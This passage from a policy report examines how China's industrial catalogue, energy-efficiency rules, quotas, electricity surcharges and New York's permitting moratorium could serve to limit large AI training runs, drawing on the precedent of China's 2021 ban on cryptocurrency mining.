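Once an activity is listed for elimination, nobody may invest in it, and banks must stop all credit and try to recover what they have already lent. Firms must shut the activity down by the deadline, and until then the price authorities may raise their electricity prices. Nobody may import, make, sell, transfer or use the eliminated technology. If a firm misses the deadline, the local government must order it to stop production or close, the environmental authority must revoke its pollution permit, and the power company must cut off its electricity. People who break these rules are liable, as are the leaders responsible.

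Some entries give their deadline in brackets. The extraction of mercury ore, for example, must end by 16 August 2032. An entry with neither a date nor a separate phase-out plan takes effect immediately.

The catalogue has force because many other decisions depend on it; it contains no fines of its own. SHINE's *New list to help investment decision*, a news report on an update of the 2005 edition, explains that regulators use the list to set policy on tax, bank credit, land and trade, and to decide which foreign investors to welcome. Provincial planners also pass it down to the agencies below them. In 2025 Shaanxi's planning commission circulated only the elimination list, the National Development and Reform Commission's *产业结构调整指导目录（2024年本）淘汰类清单*.

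### How mining came onto the list

The commission first tried to list mining in April 2019. Its draft for comment put mining in the eliminated category with no deadline, which would have meant immediate closure. The final 2019 edition, issued that autumn, left mining out. Mining therefore remained permitted, and some local governments continued to host it. According to Huanqiu's news report *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*, some projects were presented as blockchain technology, and some were disguised as cloud computing or data centres to escape supervision.

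Provinces began closing mines in the spring of 2021, before any national listing. Inner Mongolia opened a platform for the public to report miners and soon proposed tough penalties for companies involved (Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021)). Qinghai and Yunnan also took action. In June, Sichuan's planning and energy authorities announced that they had found 26 suspected mining projects and would shut down those they confirmed (China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021)). Sichuan has abundant hydropower, so coal emissions alone can't explain the campaign.

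The national rules followed on 24 September, when the commission published a joint notice on mining that it had issued with the central bank and nine other agencies. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) gives the official reasons: mining uses a lot of energy, emits a lot of carbon and contributes little to the economy.

China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) explains that the notice treated new and existing projects differently. It prohibited all new projects, including any operating under the name of a data centre, and required officials to class them as an eliminated industry. Existing projects had to leave within a time limit. Until then, they lost access to bank services, tax support and the electricity market, and had to pay a surcharge on their power. Power producers, especially small hydropower companies,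 could no longer supply miners through the grid or over a private line.

The notice thus gave mining the consequences of an elimination entry about three months before the entry existed. On 21 October the commission announced that it would add mining to the catalogue (Global Times' *China’s top economic planner to list cryptocurrency mining as abandoned industry* (2021)), and in late December it adopted the amendment, which placed mining under "outdated production processes and equipment". According to China Banking News, around the same time the commission also listed mining as "eliminated" on the national negative list of activities closed to investors.

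The 2024 edition keeps the entry, which reads only "virtual currency 'mining' activities". It sets no minimum size, so it legally covers a single machine at home as well as a hall with thousands. The September notice defines mining as the use of special machines to calculate and produce virtual currencies. The commission's policy is to drop entries for things that have disappeared in practice, provided that they pose no risk of revival and other rules cover them. It may have kept mining on the list because it still saw a risk of revival.

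The amendment came only two months after the announcement in 2021, but that speed probably reflects political agreement more than the instrument, because the same commission had used the same procedure in 2019 and failed to list mining. Provinces had already been closing mines for more than half a year when the entry took effect, so it cannot have caused those closures. The entry made the policy national and lasting, and it tied mining to every rule that refers to the catalogue.

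### Making officials and data centres answerable

A central ban on a profitable activity depends on local governments to enforce it, and they may prefer to keep the investment. The notice dealt with this by making the ban on new mining projects a criterion in assessing how well local governments save energy. An official who let a mine open could therefore damage the locality's record, in addition to facing the personal liability the catalogue already provides for.

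Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, lost his party membership in November 2021, partly because he had supported a mining company against national industrial policy. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for bribery and abuse of power. Because the case included bribery, it doesn't show how severely an official would be punished for supporting a mine alone.

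Ouyang (2021) reports in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* that the commission's spokeswoman named industrial-scale mining and state-owned organisations as the main targets in November 2021. Ouyang adds that the commission was also considering punitive tariffs for miners who paid the cheaper household price for electricity.

Enforcement also reached universities. On 12 November 2021, Peking University (2021) told all its departments to inspect their computers after higher authorities had reported mining on some of them. Most of the affected machines were infected with malware that mined for somebody else. Departments had five days to report, and the results counted towards their annual security assessment.

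The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's planning commission issued *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), a notice dated 7 June that applied to every data-centre operator in the city. Operators had to search their own sites and those of their subsidiaries, stop any cryptocurrency mining or trading by themselves or their customers, and return a signed and stamped pledge by 25 June.

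In the attached template, the operator declared that it knew the rules and promised not to mine, to take technical measures against mining by its customers, and to accept inspections. It also accepted legal penalties for any breach and agreed that the city could record the pledge and the operator's compliance on a public credit platform and publish them online. An operator that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark against its credit record.

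A pledge like this takes the authority little effort, and operators who sign it can't later claim they didn't know the rule. It also makes operators responsible for their customers, which would be useful for limiting AI training because developers often rent their computing. The Shanghai notice records what the city demanded, but not how many operators signed or whether they found any miners.

The promise to prevent misuse by customers would be much harder to keep for AI training. An operator can forbid mining software outright because a data centre has no legitimate reason to host it, but an AI data centre may use the same chips to train models lawfully below the limit and to answer users' questions. Its operator would have to add up each customer's computing, perhaps across several sites, and could not see what the customer had rented from competitors. A pledge to keep records and report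 customers above a stated computing speed would be more realistic than a pledge that no customer will exceed the limit.

### How courts treated mining contracts

After the crackdown, investors who had paid for mining wanted their money or their bitcoin. One such dispute came before the Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing. In May 2019, a company had paid a second company 10 million yuan to buy and run mining machines on its behalf. The first company received about 18 bitcoin and sued for 278 more.

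In December 2021 the court held the contract void because mining harmed the public interest. It dismissed the claim and left the parties to bear their own losses. An appeal court upheld the judgment in 2022, and the Supreme People's Court later published the dispute among its model cases on China's carbon goals. Lower courts use these cases for guidance.

When the companies signed, the catalogue in force did not list mining, and the court ruled some days before the commission adopted the amendment, so the listing was not the legal ground for the decision. Under China's Civil Code, a contract is void if it violates a mandatory provision of a law or of an administrative regulation, which is a rule made by the State Council. The catalogue is a lower-ranking rule issued by the commission. To void a contract over a catalogue entry, a court would normally need a further ground, such as the public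 interest or public order.

Voiding contracts makes a ban more effective, because few customers will prepay for a service if they cannot sue for it. It also makes investment riskier before any ban exists. An AI developer that rents a cluster for several years could lose its prepayment if courts took the same view of a later limit on training, even though nothing was wrong with the contract when the parties signed it. A drafter could avoid this by stating what happens to existing contracts, for example that customers can reclaim payments for computing they have not yet received. Chinese courts may not void every such contract, since the evidence here is a single model case.

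### What the 2024 edition contains on AI and data centres

Artificial intelligence has its own heading in the encouraged list. The entries under it include AI chips and "intelligent infrastructure", which covers big-data facilities and high-efficiency computing. In the section on the information industry, the National Development and Reform Commission encourages cloud computing, high-performance computers and the manufacture of servers that perform at least 10^13 operations a second. A single H100 is about a hundred times faster than that. The encouraged list also includes seabed data centres, as a type of marine equipment. The restricted list has one entry for the information industry, which covers factories that make video-CD players.

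No entry in the restricted or eliminated lists names data centres, but both lists end with general entries covering any process, technology or equipment that fails mandatory national standards on safety, environmental protection, energy use, water use or quality. If the state set a mandatory energy standard for data centres, a site that failed it would fall under these entries without any change to the catalogue. This would not affect most large training clusters, because they are already efficient.

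A mandatory safety standard for AI training might use the same route. The general entries don't specify what kind of safety they mean, although the commission presumably had industrial accidents in mind. This would quickly give a training limit the catalogue's consequences, but a standard would first have to set the limit.

### A list built to close small plants

Most size limits in the elimination list are minimum sizes. The restricted list often sets a higher minimum for new plants. Where it does, the smallest plants must close, nobody may build medium-sized ones, and large ones are free to expand. The figures below omit some exceptions for particular regions and products.

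| Plant | Eliminated | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blast furnaces making iron for steel | 400 m³ or less | Over 400 and under 1,200 m³ |
| Steel converters | 30 tonnes or less | Over 30 and under 100 tonnes |
| Crude-oil distillation units | 2 million tonnes a year or less | Under 10 million tonnes a year |
| Plasterboard lines | Under 10 million m² a year | Under 30 million m² a year |

Closing small, old plants makes sense in heavy industry because they usually use more energy and pollute more per tonne. When they close, production moves to bigger plants. SHINE reported that an earlier revision of the catalogue raised the minimum sizes for coal mines, refineries and blast furnaces. If the state treated AI clusters the same way, it would close the small ones and push training into the largest and most efficient, which are the ones a training limit is meant to stop.

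There are fewer precedents for maximum sizes. The restricted list forbids new main roads wider than 40 metres in small cities and 70 metres in large ones, and public squares above a limit that ranges from 1 to 5 hectares, depending on the city. It also includes villas, golf courses and racecourses, none of which are outdated. The restrictions on villas and golf courses date from the first edition, when the government wanted to protect the environment and prevent what an official called "blind investment" (China Daily's *China limits building of villas, golf courses* (2005)). A limit on oversized training clusters would be more like these entries than like the one on mining.

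The best precedent in the elimination list is an entry on tourism that exceeds an area's ecological carrying capacity. Tourism itself is in the encouraged list and only the excess is eliminated, which is how a limit on training would have to work. But a training entry would need a number. The tourism entry doesn't say how many visitors are too many, so it works only if somebody else calculates the capacity.

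### Why AI would be harder to list than mining

The state condemned mining because it used a lot of electricity and produced little benefit. It could close the whole industry without giving up anything it had planned. But the commission wants more AI, and the 2021 notice required officials to distinguish mining from big data and cloud computing. Large AI training clusters belong to the latter category, which is protected.

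The difference would also affect local enforcement. A city that closed a cryptocurrency mine improved its energy-saving record and lost an activity the central government disapproved of, whereas a city that closed a training cluster would lose an encouraged investment and possibly a leading firm. Its officials would have good reason to accept the operator's claim that the site only performed inference, which an inspector could not disprove from the chips alone. Unless the central government changed how it assesses local officials, they might undermine the limit instead of enforcing it.

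An entry for AI training is still technically possible, because the catalogue already divides some industries between encouraged and eliminated parts. It encourages blockchain services "within the scope the state permits" but lists cryptocurrency mining for elimination. It also encourages online education, but excludes school-subject tutoring for pupils and online courses for children aged three to six. The commission could divide AI computing in the same way once the government decided that training above a certain scale was undesirable.

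### A hypothetical entry

The entry below uses the previous section's definition of a covered training cluster, with its threshold of 3 x 10^19 FLOP/s. Its first line would go in the eliminated list and its second in the restricted list.

> Training AI models on a covered training cluster without a permit from the competent department of the State Council (clusters already operating: 31 December 2028)
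>
> New, expanded or re-equipped covered training clusters, except those with such a permit

The first line names an activity, as the mining entry does. If it named the chips instead, the general ban on importing, selling and using eliminated equipment would apply to them, and even hospitals and universities could not use them. Because only the activity is listed, owners could still switch the chips to inference or sell them. The limit would therefore cost them less than the mining ban cost owners of single-purpose machines, but the chips would remain available for a secret training run.

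The second line blocks new clusters because banks may not lend for a restricted project, and land, construction and environmental offices may not process its paperwork. It includes "re-equipped" because the state allows owners of existing restricted plants to modernise them. Modernising a steelworks saves energy, but new chips in a training cluster would increase the computing the limit was meant to contain.

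The criteria for the eliminated list refer to outdated technology that wastes resources, pollutes or is unsafe, which describes a modern training cluster poorly. They also mention violations of laws and regulations, so the soundest approach would be to prohibit unpermitted training in a law or State Council regulation first and then list it. A regulation would also give courts a firmer basis for deciding what happens to contracts. The entry would still sit under a heading for outdated processes unless the commission created a new one.

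The encouraged list would also need an exception. Otherwise a local government could approve a cluster as "high-efficiency computing infrastructure" while another agency tried to close it. The commission could add "except covered training clusters without a permit" to that entry, as it did with online education.

The definition is too long for the catalogue, where most entries are a line or two long. A joint notice could contain it, as with mining, along with the rules for measuring speed and for clusters spread over several sites. The agencies could then update the threshold for new chips without amending the catalogue. But a few agencies could also raise or lower the threshold with little public debate, and firms planning an investment over several years would find the rule hard to predict.

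Existing clusters would need the deadline in the first line. Without it, the entry would take effect immediately and banks would have to recover their loans. A cluster at the threshold, with 30,000 H100s, is worth about $1 billion at the hardware price Pilz and colleagues estimate for Colossus, about $35,000 per chip. A deadline would give the owner time to apply for a permit or convert the cluster to inference, but it would also give developers a reason to rush their largest training runs before it passes. The power surcharge that the catalogue allows before a deadline would be too small to stop them.

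The threshold would already affect clusters in China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Horinger data centre has roughly 77,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times the threshold if the chips can work together on one run. The notice would also need a limit on total FLOP to cover long runs on smaller clusters.

Linking the limit to an international agreement might be easier than presenting it as industrial policy. The elimination list already includes ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs, with a note that the state will phase them out according to its plan for meeting international conventions. If China joined a treaty on large training runs, the commission could list those runs with a similar note, without having to claim that AI training is outdated or worthless.

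Other governments could copy the method by listing activities in a schedule to a statute and making rules on lending, planning and grid connections refer to that schedule. In China, such references existed long before the commission listed mining. A government without them would have to legislate for each one, and would lose most of the speed that makes the catalogue attractive.

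## Energy rules: efficiency standards, consumption quotas and electricity prices

The mining entry in China's catalogue condemns an activity outright. Energy rules leave the activity legal and regulate the electricity it uses. Whether such a rule could limit AI training depends on whether it restricts the amount of computing or only the energy that each unit of computing takes. A short equation separates the two:

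training compute = electricity used x (1 / PUE) x FLOP per kWh reaching the computers

An efficiency standard lowers the PUE or raises the FLOP per kWh, so the same electricity yields more training compute. A quota limits how much electricity can be used. A surcharge raises the price of each kilowatt-hour without limiting consumption.

### Limits on PUE

China's main efficiency rules for data centres are in an action plan that the National Development and Reform Commission and three other agencies issued in July 2024. It aimed to bring the country's average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025. New and expanded large sites were to reach 1.25, or 1.2 at the national computing hubs, the regions where the state wants to concentrate data centres. The plan does not cap the industry's total consumption. Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024) reported that data centres' power use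 was expected to grow by 15% a year.

Beijing is stricter with existing sites. The city's plan for improving them, 北京市经济和信息化局's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）*, sets a power usage effectiveness (PUE) limit of 1.35 for data centres that use at least 5 million kWh a year, an average draw of about 570 kW. Sites above the limit have paid a surcharge since 2026. The city also pays up to 30 million yuan towards an improvement project and encourages large old data centres to convert to AI computing.

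Germany set its limits in the Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which the government now wants to relax. Mittelstand Cafe's *Energieverbrauchseffektivität von 1,2*, an item on a press-release portal, summarises the current Act. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) contains the proposed changes.

| Rule | Sites covered | PUE limit | State in late 2026 |
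| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, national plan | New or expanded large sites | 1.25, or 1.2 at hubs | Target date was the end of 2025 |
| Beijing | Existing sites using 5 million kWh a year or more | 1.35 | Surcharge since 2026 |
| Germany, Act of 2023 | 300 kW or more | Existing sites: 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030. New sites: 1.2 within two years | In force |
| Germany, government bill | 500 kW or more | Existing sites: 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030. New sites: 1.2 within four years | In parliament |
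| European Union | Above 500 kW | None | Reporting duty in force, label in draft |

The German parliament first debated the bill on 24 September 2026. According to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026), the government wants to remove requirements that go beyond EU law. It expects the whole bill, most of which does not concern data centres, to save businesses about 760 million euros a year in compliance costs. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article critical of the bill, expected parliament to pass it in November. The stricter limits remain in force until the bill becomes law.

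Experts disagreed about the bill at a hearing on 5 October, which the Bundestag's *Unterschiedliche Bewertungen der Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) summarises. Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automation, warned that the bill would raise energy use and emissions. Günter Eggers of the German Datacenter Association welcomed ambitious standards but wanted them to measure only what operators can influence. This matters most to firms that rent out space. Some cooling runs however much equipment their customers install, so a half-empty hall usually has a worse PUE than a full one. The bill would still judge sites on their annual average, which causes practical difficulties for many operators, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*.

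The EU so far imposes only a reporting duty on data-centre operators. According to the European Commission, this duty dates from the 2023 revision of the Energy Efficiency Directive, and a 2024 regulation standardised what operators must report. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* describes a revised draft of a rating scheme with an electronic label, which the Commission published on 2 July 2026. *EU-Rechenzentren* (2026), a page for investors that relays press reports, adds that the label would run from A to G, with an A for a PUE of 1.15 or less, and that the first labels are due in August 2027. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres amid concerns over soaring power* (2026) reports that the Commission will assess by 2027 whether binding minimum standards are needed, and that EU data-centre capacity is expected to grow from 12 GW in 2025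 to 28 GW in 2030.

### Why a better PUE can mean more training

Suppose a site can draw 100 MW and has a PUE of 1.5, so its computers get 67 MW. If the operator cuts the PUE to 1.2, they get 83 MW, which is 25% more. If each H100 uses 1.27 kW, including its share of the server's power, the site can then run about 65,000 chips instead of 52,000, and a 90-day training run can reach 2.0 x 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.6 x 10^26.

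The effect of a PUE limit depends on whether power or chips are scarce. A developer that can get only 100 MW from the grid will use the power it saves to run more chips. A developer that has only 52,000 chips will instead draw 80 MW, which saves energy without changing the amount of computing. The limit does not reduce training in either case. It could do so only by making a site too expensive to build or keep open, which is unlikely for a large AI cluster. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AI data centres averaged a PUE of 1.10 in 2025, already below every limit in the table. The German average for all data centres was 1.43, so the limits mainly affect older and smaller sites with ordinary servers.

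A PUE limit also doesn't cover the efficiency of the computers themselves. An operator that replaces H100s with Rubin GPUs may more than double its training compute per kilowatt-hour while its PUE stays the same.

PUE limits are attractive as energy policy because operators can measure PUE with ordinary meters and save on electricity when it falls. For a compute limit, their main use is probably the data that comes with them. An authority could use a register of sites, with their power and location, to decide where to look for large clusters. Such data can be incomplete, as in the German register published in August 2026. Of an estimated 1,000 data centres that must report, 319 did so publicly under their names and another 166 anonymously. About a third of Germany's data centres already meet future PUE requirements, while a third of those reporting individually have a PUE above 1.5. The sites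 that did not report may well have higher PUEs.

The German bill also has a gap in enforcement. An operator who intentionally or negligently breaches the PUE limits commits an offence punishable by a fine, but the provision on spot checks lists only energy management systems, savings plans and reports, not the PUE limits.

### Half-empty sites and efficient servers

Under the Chinese plan, planners should also "in principle" not plan any new cluster or large site in a city whose data centres have been running for over a year with less than half of their rack space in use. This rule can stop construction, but it hardly limits computing, because a developer can put its chips in the empty racks, if these can power and cool them, or build in another city. The rule also stops applying once half of the rack space is in use.

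New and expanded data centres should also use servers that reach the energy-saving level of a national server standard, and the commission wants further standards for energy per unit of computing power. These standards would set a minimum for FLOP per kWh, which PUE does not measure, but they would not limit how much electricity a site uses.

### The H20: an efficiency rule for AI chips

A minimum standard can still reduce the supply of computing if buyers cannot get anything that meets it. This nearly happened with the H20, a chip that NVIDIA made slower than its best products so that American export rules would allow its sale to China.

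On 26 March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission was advising Chinese companies to use chips that met new energy-efficiency requirements, which Nvidia's H20 did not meet (*Nvidia China sales threatened by new environmental rules*, 2025). Harici's *Beijing’s energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China* specifies that the advice applied to new data centres and expansions of existing ones. A chip with reduced speed is likely to do badly in an efficiency test because it performs fewer operations per watt.

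According to Quartz, also relaying the Financial Times, the commission had advised companies such as Alibaba and Tencent not to buy the H20, but it had not strictly enforced the rules and sales had not suffered. Orders had risen since January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The reports therefore don't support some headlines suggesting that the rules were about to end H20 sales. NVIDIA was seeking a meeting with the commission's chairman and had reportedly adjusted the chip to comply. These accounts all rely on one newspaper's reading of documents, and the public plan of 2024 doesn't name any chip.

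China later acted more directly by banning certain NVIDIA chips in September 2025. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that companies then faced higher electricity costs because Chinese chips are less efficient, and that local governments responded by cutting power bills by up to half for some large data centres using domestic chips. The efficiency rule therefore seems likely to have also been a way to favour domestic suppliers, since a government that cared mainly about efficiency would be unlikely to subsidise less efficient chips.

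The case shows that an energy authority can regulate AI hardware through a technical standard, without a law on AI. Strict enforcement would have reduced Chinese companies' access to computing in 2025, because export controls kept the better NVIDIA chips from them and domestic chips were in short supply. In a country that can buy the newest chips, the same standard would only speed up their adoption. A limit on training needs a maximum, and an efficiency standard that set one would have to ban chips above a certain efficiency.

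### Quotas and the energy review of new projects

For years, China has set its provinces targets for both energy intensity (the energy used per unit of GDP) and total energy consumption, a system officials call dual control. Provinces divide their targets among cities and large firms.

An intensity target doesn't limit computing, because a province can double its electricity use and still meet the target if its GDP more than doubles. An AI cluster's effect on the target depends on where its revenue is booked. If a developer trains in Inner Mongolia and earns its revenue in Beijing, the electricity counts against Inner Mongolia and most of the GDP is credited to Beijing. Only the target for total consumption caps electricity use, and the cap applies to the whole province, so local officials can make room for a training cluster by restricting a cement works.

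The energy review of new projects applies these targets to particular sites. An investor in a large project must get its planned energy use approved before construction begins. Under the 2024 plan, reviewers of data centres also examine the share of renewable electricity, and inspectors later check whether the operator has complied with the approval. The plan encourages provinces to make new data centres offset their consumption by closing inefficient old ones, so that total energy use stays level or falls. A province that applied this strictly would cap its data centres' electricity use, but computing could still grow because the new chips would do far more with the same energy.

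The review could also be used to block large training clusters, since each project is reviewed before its chips are bought. At present it favours them, because under the plan local governments are to speed up the review for AI computing centres in the national programme and guarantee their power supply.

In August 2024 the State Council also published a plan to move from dual control of energy to dual control of carbon emissions. In the five years from 2026, the main target is emissions per unit of GDP, with total emissions as a secondary target. This suits climate policy, because a factory that runs on wind power no longer uses up its province's allowance, but it makes the system even less useful for limiting computing. Under the 2024 plan, new data centres at the hubs should get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. If green power counts as free of emissions, a site at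 80% can use five times as much electricity under a given carbon limit as one that runs entirely on fossil power, and a site that uses only green power would face no limit.

Data centres also produce only a small share of China's emissions. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites a government researcher's estimate that this share could reach 1% by the end of 2025. A province short of carbon allowance has larger sources of emissions to cut.

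### How firms responded to energy quotas

The best evidence on what firms do under a quota comes from Chinese heavy industry. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme that began in 2006 and covered 1,008 firms in nine energy-intensive industries. These firms together used 47% of China's industrial energy. The government chose every firm in those industries that had used more than 180,000 tonnes of coal equivalent in 2004, so no firm could stay off the list by cutting consumption after the announcement.

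The programme's official aims were to save energy and improve efficiency. Officials found both too hard to monitor, so in practice they gave each firm a quota for its energy use, based on its past consumption and the growth they expected in its industry. Outside auditors checked the firms every year, and the central government assessed provincial leaders on the results.

Chen and colleagues compared the regulated firms with somewhat smaller ones that came under a similar programme only after 2011. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2006. Afterwards the regulated firms' energy use fell by 13 to 16% relative to the others, and their output by 10 to 23%, depending on the statistical controls. The firms met their quotas by producing less, and their energy use per unit of output did not measurably improve. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 4% from the programme, compared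 with the 20% the government had wanted.

Some of that production moved to sister companies. The study used business registrations to find firms linked to the regulated ones by ownership stakes of at least 25%. Those in the same narrow line of business raised their output by about 12%, while those in other lines did not. Each regulated firm had on average 2.45 sister companies in its own line, each producing about a fifth as much as it did, so their combined gain equalled nearly 6% of the regulated firm's output. The study estimates that 40% of the lost output moved within the group.

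Unrelated competitors also grew. Using a model that includes both effects, Chen and colleagues estimate that the programme cut the industries' total energy use by 4%, or 48 million tonnes of coal equivalent a year. Taking the regulated firms' own figures at face value would give about 100 million tonnes. The government had looked only at those firms, judged the programme a success and extended it to some 16,000 firms.

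The energy results apply only partly to AI because they come mainly from industries such as steel and chemicals, which run mostly on coal. Computing is also easier to move than steelmaking. A developer can rent chips in another province or abroad within days, so leakage of computing in general is probably above 40%. A single frontier training run is harder to move because it needs one large cluster, and a sister company's few small clusters can't replace it.

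In the study's model, quotas for whole corporate groups save 10% more energy than quotas for single firms at the same economic cost, because a group gains nothing by moving production between its firms. An electricity quota for AI training should therefore cover the developer's whole group and the computing it rents from others. It would apply only to the covered training clusters defined earlier, since a quota on all of a group's data centres would also restrict unrelated services such as email.

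At the rates of efficiency improvement given earlier, the authority would have to cut such a quota by 25 to 29% every year just to hold training compute constant. Basing quotas on past consumption, as the Chinese officials did, would also favour established developers over new ones.

Despite these problems, a quota is the energy rule closest to a real limit on training, because it also restricts long runs on small clusters.

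### Differential electricity pricing

China, for example, applies differential electricity pricing to aluminium smelters, using a formula that the National Development and Reform Commission published in August 2021. Smelters pay the normal price if they use no more than a set amount of electricity per tonne of liquid aluminium. The limit was 13,650 kWh in 2022 and has been 13,300 kWh since 2025. For every 20 kWh above the limit, or part of 20 kWh, the price rises by 0.01 yuan per kWh on all the electricity used to make the metal.

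A smelter that uses 13,500 kWh per tonne is 200 kWh, or ten steps, over the limit. It pays an extra 0.10 yuan per kWh, or 1,350 yuan per tonne, which is a heavy charge for that excess. Because the surcharge depends on energy used per tonne and not on total output, a smelter just within the limit can double its production without paying it.

The rules for collecting the surcharge on smelters would be useful in any other surcharge. Provinces inspect every smelter in the first quarter of the year and publish the names and rates of those that must pay. Smelters with their own power plants pay too. After a merger or split, the company that uses the production line pays the surcharge. A smelter that has not paid within 90 days owes 1.5 times the amount. The grid company keeps 10% of the money, and the province spends the rest on energy saving and the power system.

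Beijing's surcharge on data centres is much gentler because it applies only to the electricity a site uses beyond what a PUE of 1.35 would require. As a share of the site's total electricity, this excess is its PUE minus 1.35, divided by its PUE. The rate is 0.20 yuan per kWh up to a PUE of 1.7 and 0.50 yuan above that. A site with a PUE of 1.5 pays the surcharge on 10% of its electricity, which adds an average of 0.02 yuan per kWh. A modern AI cluster with a PUE of 1.10 pays no surcharge.

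Other surcharges depend on the activity. In Shanghai, under rules that ran from May 2021 to May 2026, firms paid an extra 0.20 yuan per kWh for equipment in the catalogue's restricted category and 0.50 yuan for eliminated equipment (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization). If the equipment had no separate meter, the surcharge applied to the firm's whole consumption. This gave operators a reason to meter it separately, and separate metering would help an authority that wanted to know how much power a training cluster uses.

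The 2021 notice extended this kind of pricing to cryptocurrency mining by imposing a surcharge on mines that had not yet closed. At Shanghai's rate for eliminated equipment, and a normal price of 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the surcharge would raise a miner's electricity bill by about 90%. It is not known how many miners the surcharge alone drove out, because officials were closing mines at the same time.

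### What a surcharge would add to a training run

A 100 MW site using H100s holds about 71,000 chips. In 90 days at full power, it uses 216 GWh and performs 2.2 x 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the cost of this run at an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar and a price of $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the computing hardware, as derived earlier from Colossus. With an assumed life of four years, the chips lose about 6% of their value during the run.

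| Item | Price or rate | Cost for the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 8 cents per kWh | $17 million |
| Surcharge, restricted rate | 0.20 yuan (2.9 cents) per kWh | $6 million |
| Surcharge, eliminated rate | 0.50 yuan (7.1 cents) per kWh | $15 million |
| Wear on the chips over 90 days | 6% of their price | $154 million |
| Buying the chips | $35,000 each | $2.5 billion |

The higher surcharge nearly doubles the electricity bill but adds only about 9% to the run's combined cost of electricity and chips. It comes to $15 million, or 0.6% of the chips' $2.5 billion purchase price, and a developer that has already bought the chips would not leave them idle to save that amount. To double the cost of the run, the surcharge would have to be about 5.5 yuan per kWh, eleven times Shanghai's higher rate.

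These figures probably overstate the effect, since a site rarely draws its full power all the time. Newer chips weaken the surcharge further, because the higher rate costs about $7 million per 10^26 FLOP with H100s and $3 million with Rubins. The surcharge would matter more to owners of old chips that have already paid for themselves, because electricity is then the main remaining expense. It is meant to shrink clusters, but these owners might instead replace their chips with more efficient ones.

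A surcharge still has practical advantages, since it raises money and utilities can collect it with the ordinary bill. A developer that values a run highly enough can pay the surcharge and proceed, which is acceptable if the aim is to make developers pay for their effect on the grid but a serious defect if it is to prevent runs above a certain size. Developers can also easily avoid a local surcharge by training elsewhere.

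Some Chinese local governments are instead lowering electricity prices for AI. Semafor reports that some of the largest sites with domestic chips get their power at half price. At that rate, a 100 MW training run would save almost $9 million, more than Shanghai's lower surcharge would add.

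## Withholding permits and grid connections from large data centres

Permits and grid connections matter mostly at the start of a data centre's life, because an operator can't build the site or switch it on without them, whereas quotas and surcharges apply for as long as it runs. A state usually pauses permits and connections while it writes new rules. It can also ration them, which means it continues to grant them but limits the total capacity or chooses who gets it.

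### How New York's pause works

New York became the first American state with a data centre moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), nearly 12 GW of data centres were then waiting for grid connections, and more than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025.

The order applies to permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation. To decide whether to hold an application, officials have to answer four questions:

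1. Can the site consume 50 MW or more? Because the test is what a site can consume, an operator can't avoid it by running at part load. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) adds that a group of facilities on adjoining sites counts as one data centre.
2. What is the site mainly for? The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state supports.
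3. Does the permit involve discretion? The department holds permits for which officials weigh a project's merits, including certain air, water and wetlands permits. It still grants ministerial ones, which any applicant gets by meeting fixed conditions, such as coverage under an existing general permit for discharges into water.
4. Had the department declared the application complete before the order? If so, it goes ahead as usual.

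If an application fails all these tests, the department stops processing it without rejecting it or sending it back. The same applies to expansions of existing data centres. Towns can still issue their own zoning and building permits, and a large project that needs only those may be able to proceed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*. Towns can also be stricter than the state. East Fishkill adopted its own three-year pause in June after a 1 GW project appeared in the grid queue (WAMC, *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan*, 2026).

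The state's pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a final generic environmental impact statement. The statement covers data centres across the whole state rather than a single site. It must address energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the department must hold a public hearing on it.

Phillips Lytle noted that Executive Order 62 sets no deadline for the study, although the governor's press release describes a pause of up to one year. The missing deadline could matter because a late study would prolong the pause, and the state was very late with the study that its 2022 mining law required. The halt under that law ended on a fixed date regardless of the study. In related work, the department must hold a technical conference on grid connections by 31 December 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February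 2027.

The order has two weaknesses as a limit on AI training. First, none of the study's topics concerns what the computers are used for, so the state could finish the study and lift the pause without considering AI models. Second, a developer that trains models and keeps them in-house might claim the research exemption by arguing that its cluster is primarily used for research. Davis Polk already advises clients to consider whether an exemption applies or whether they can restructure a project to stay below 50 MW.

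### The stricter bill awaiting the governor

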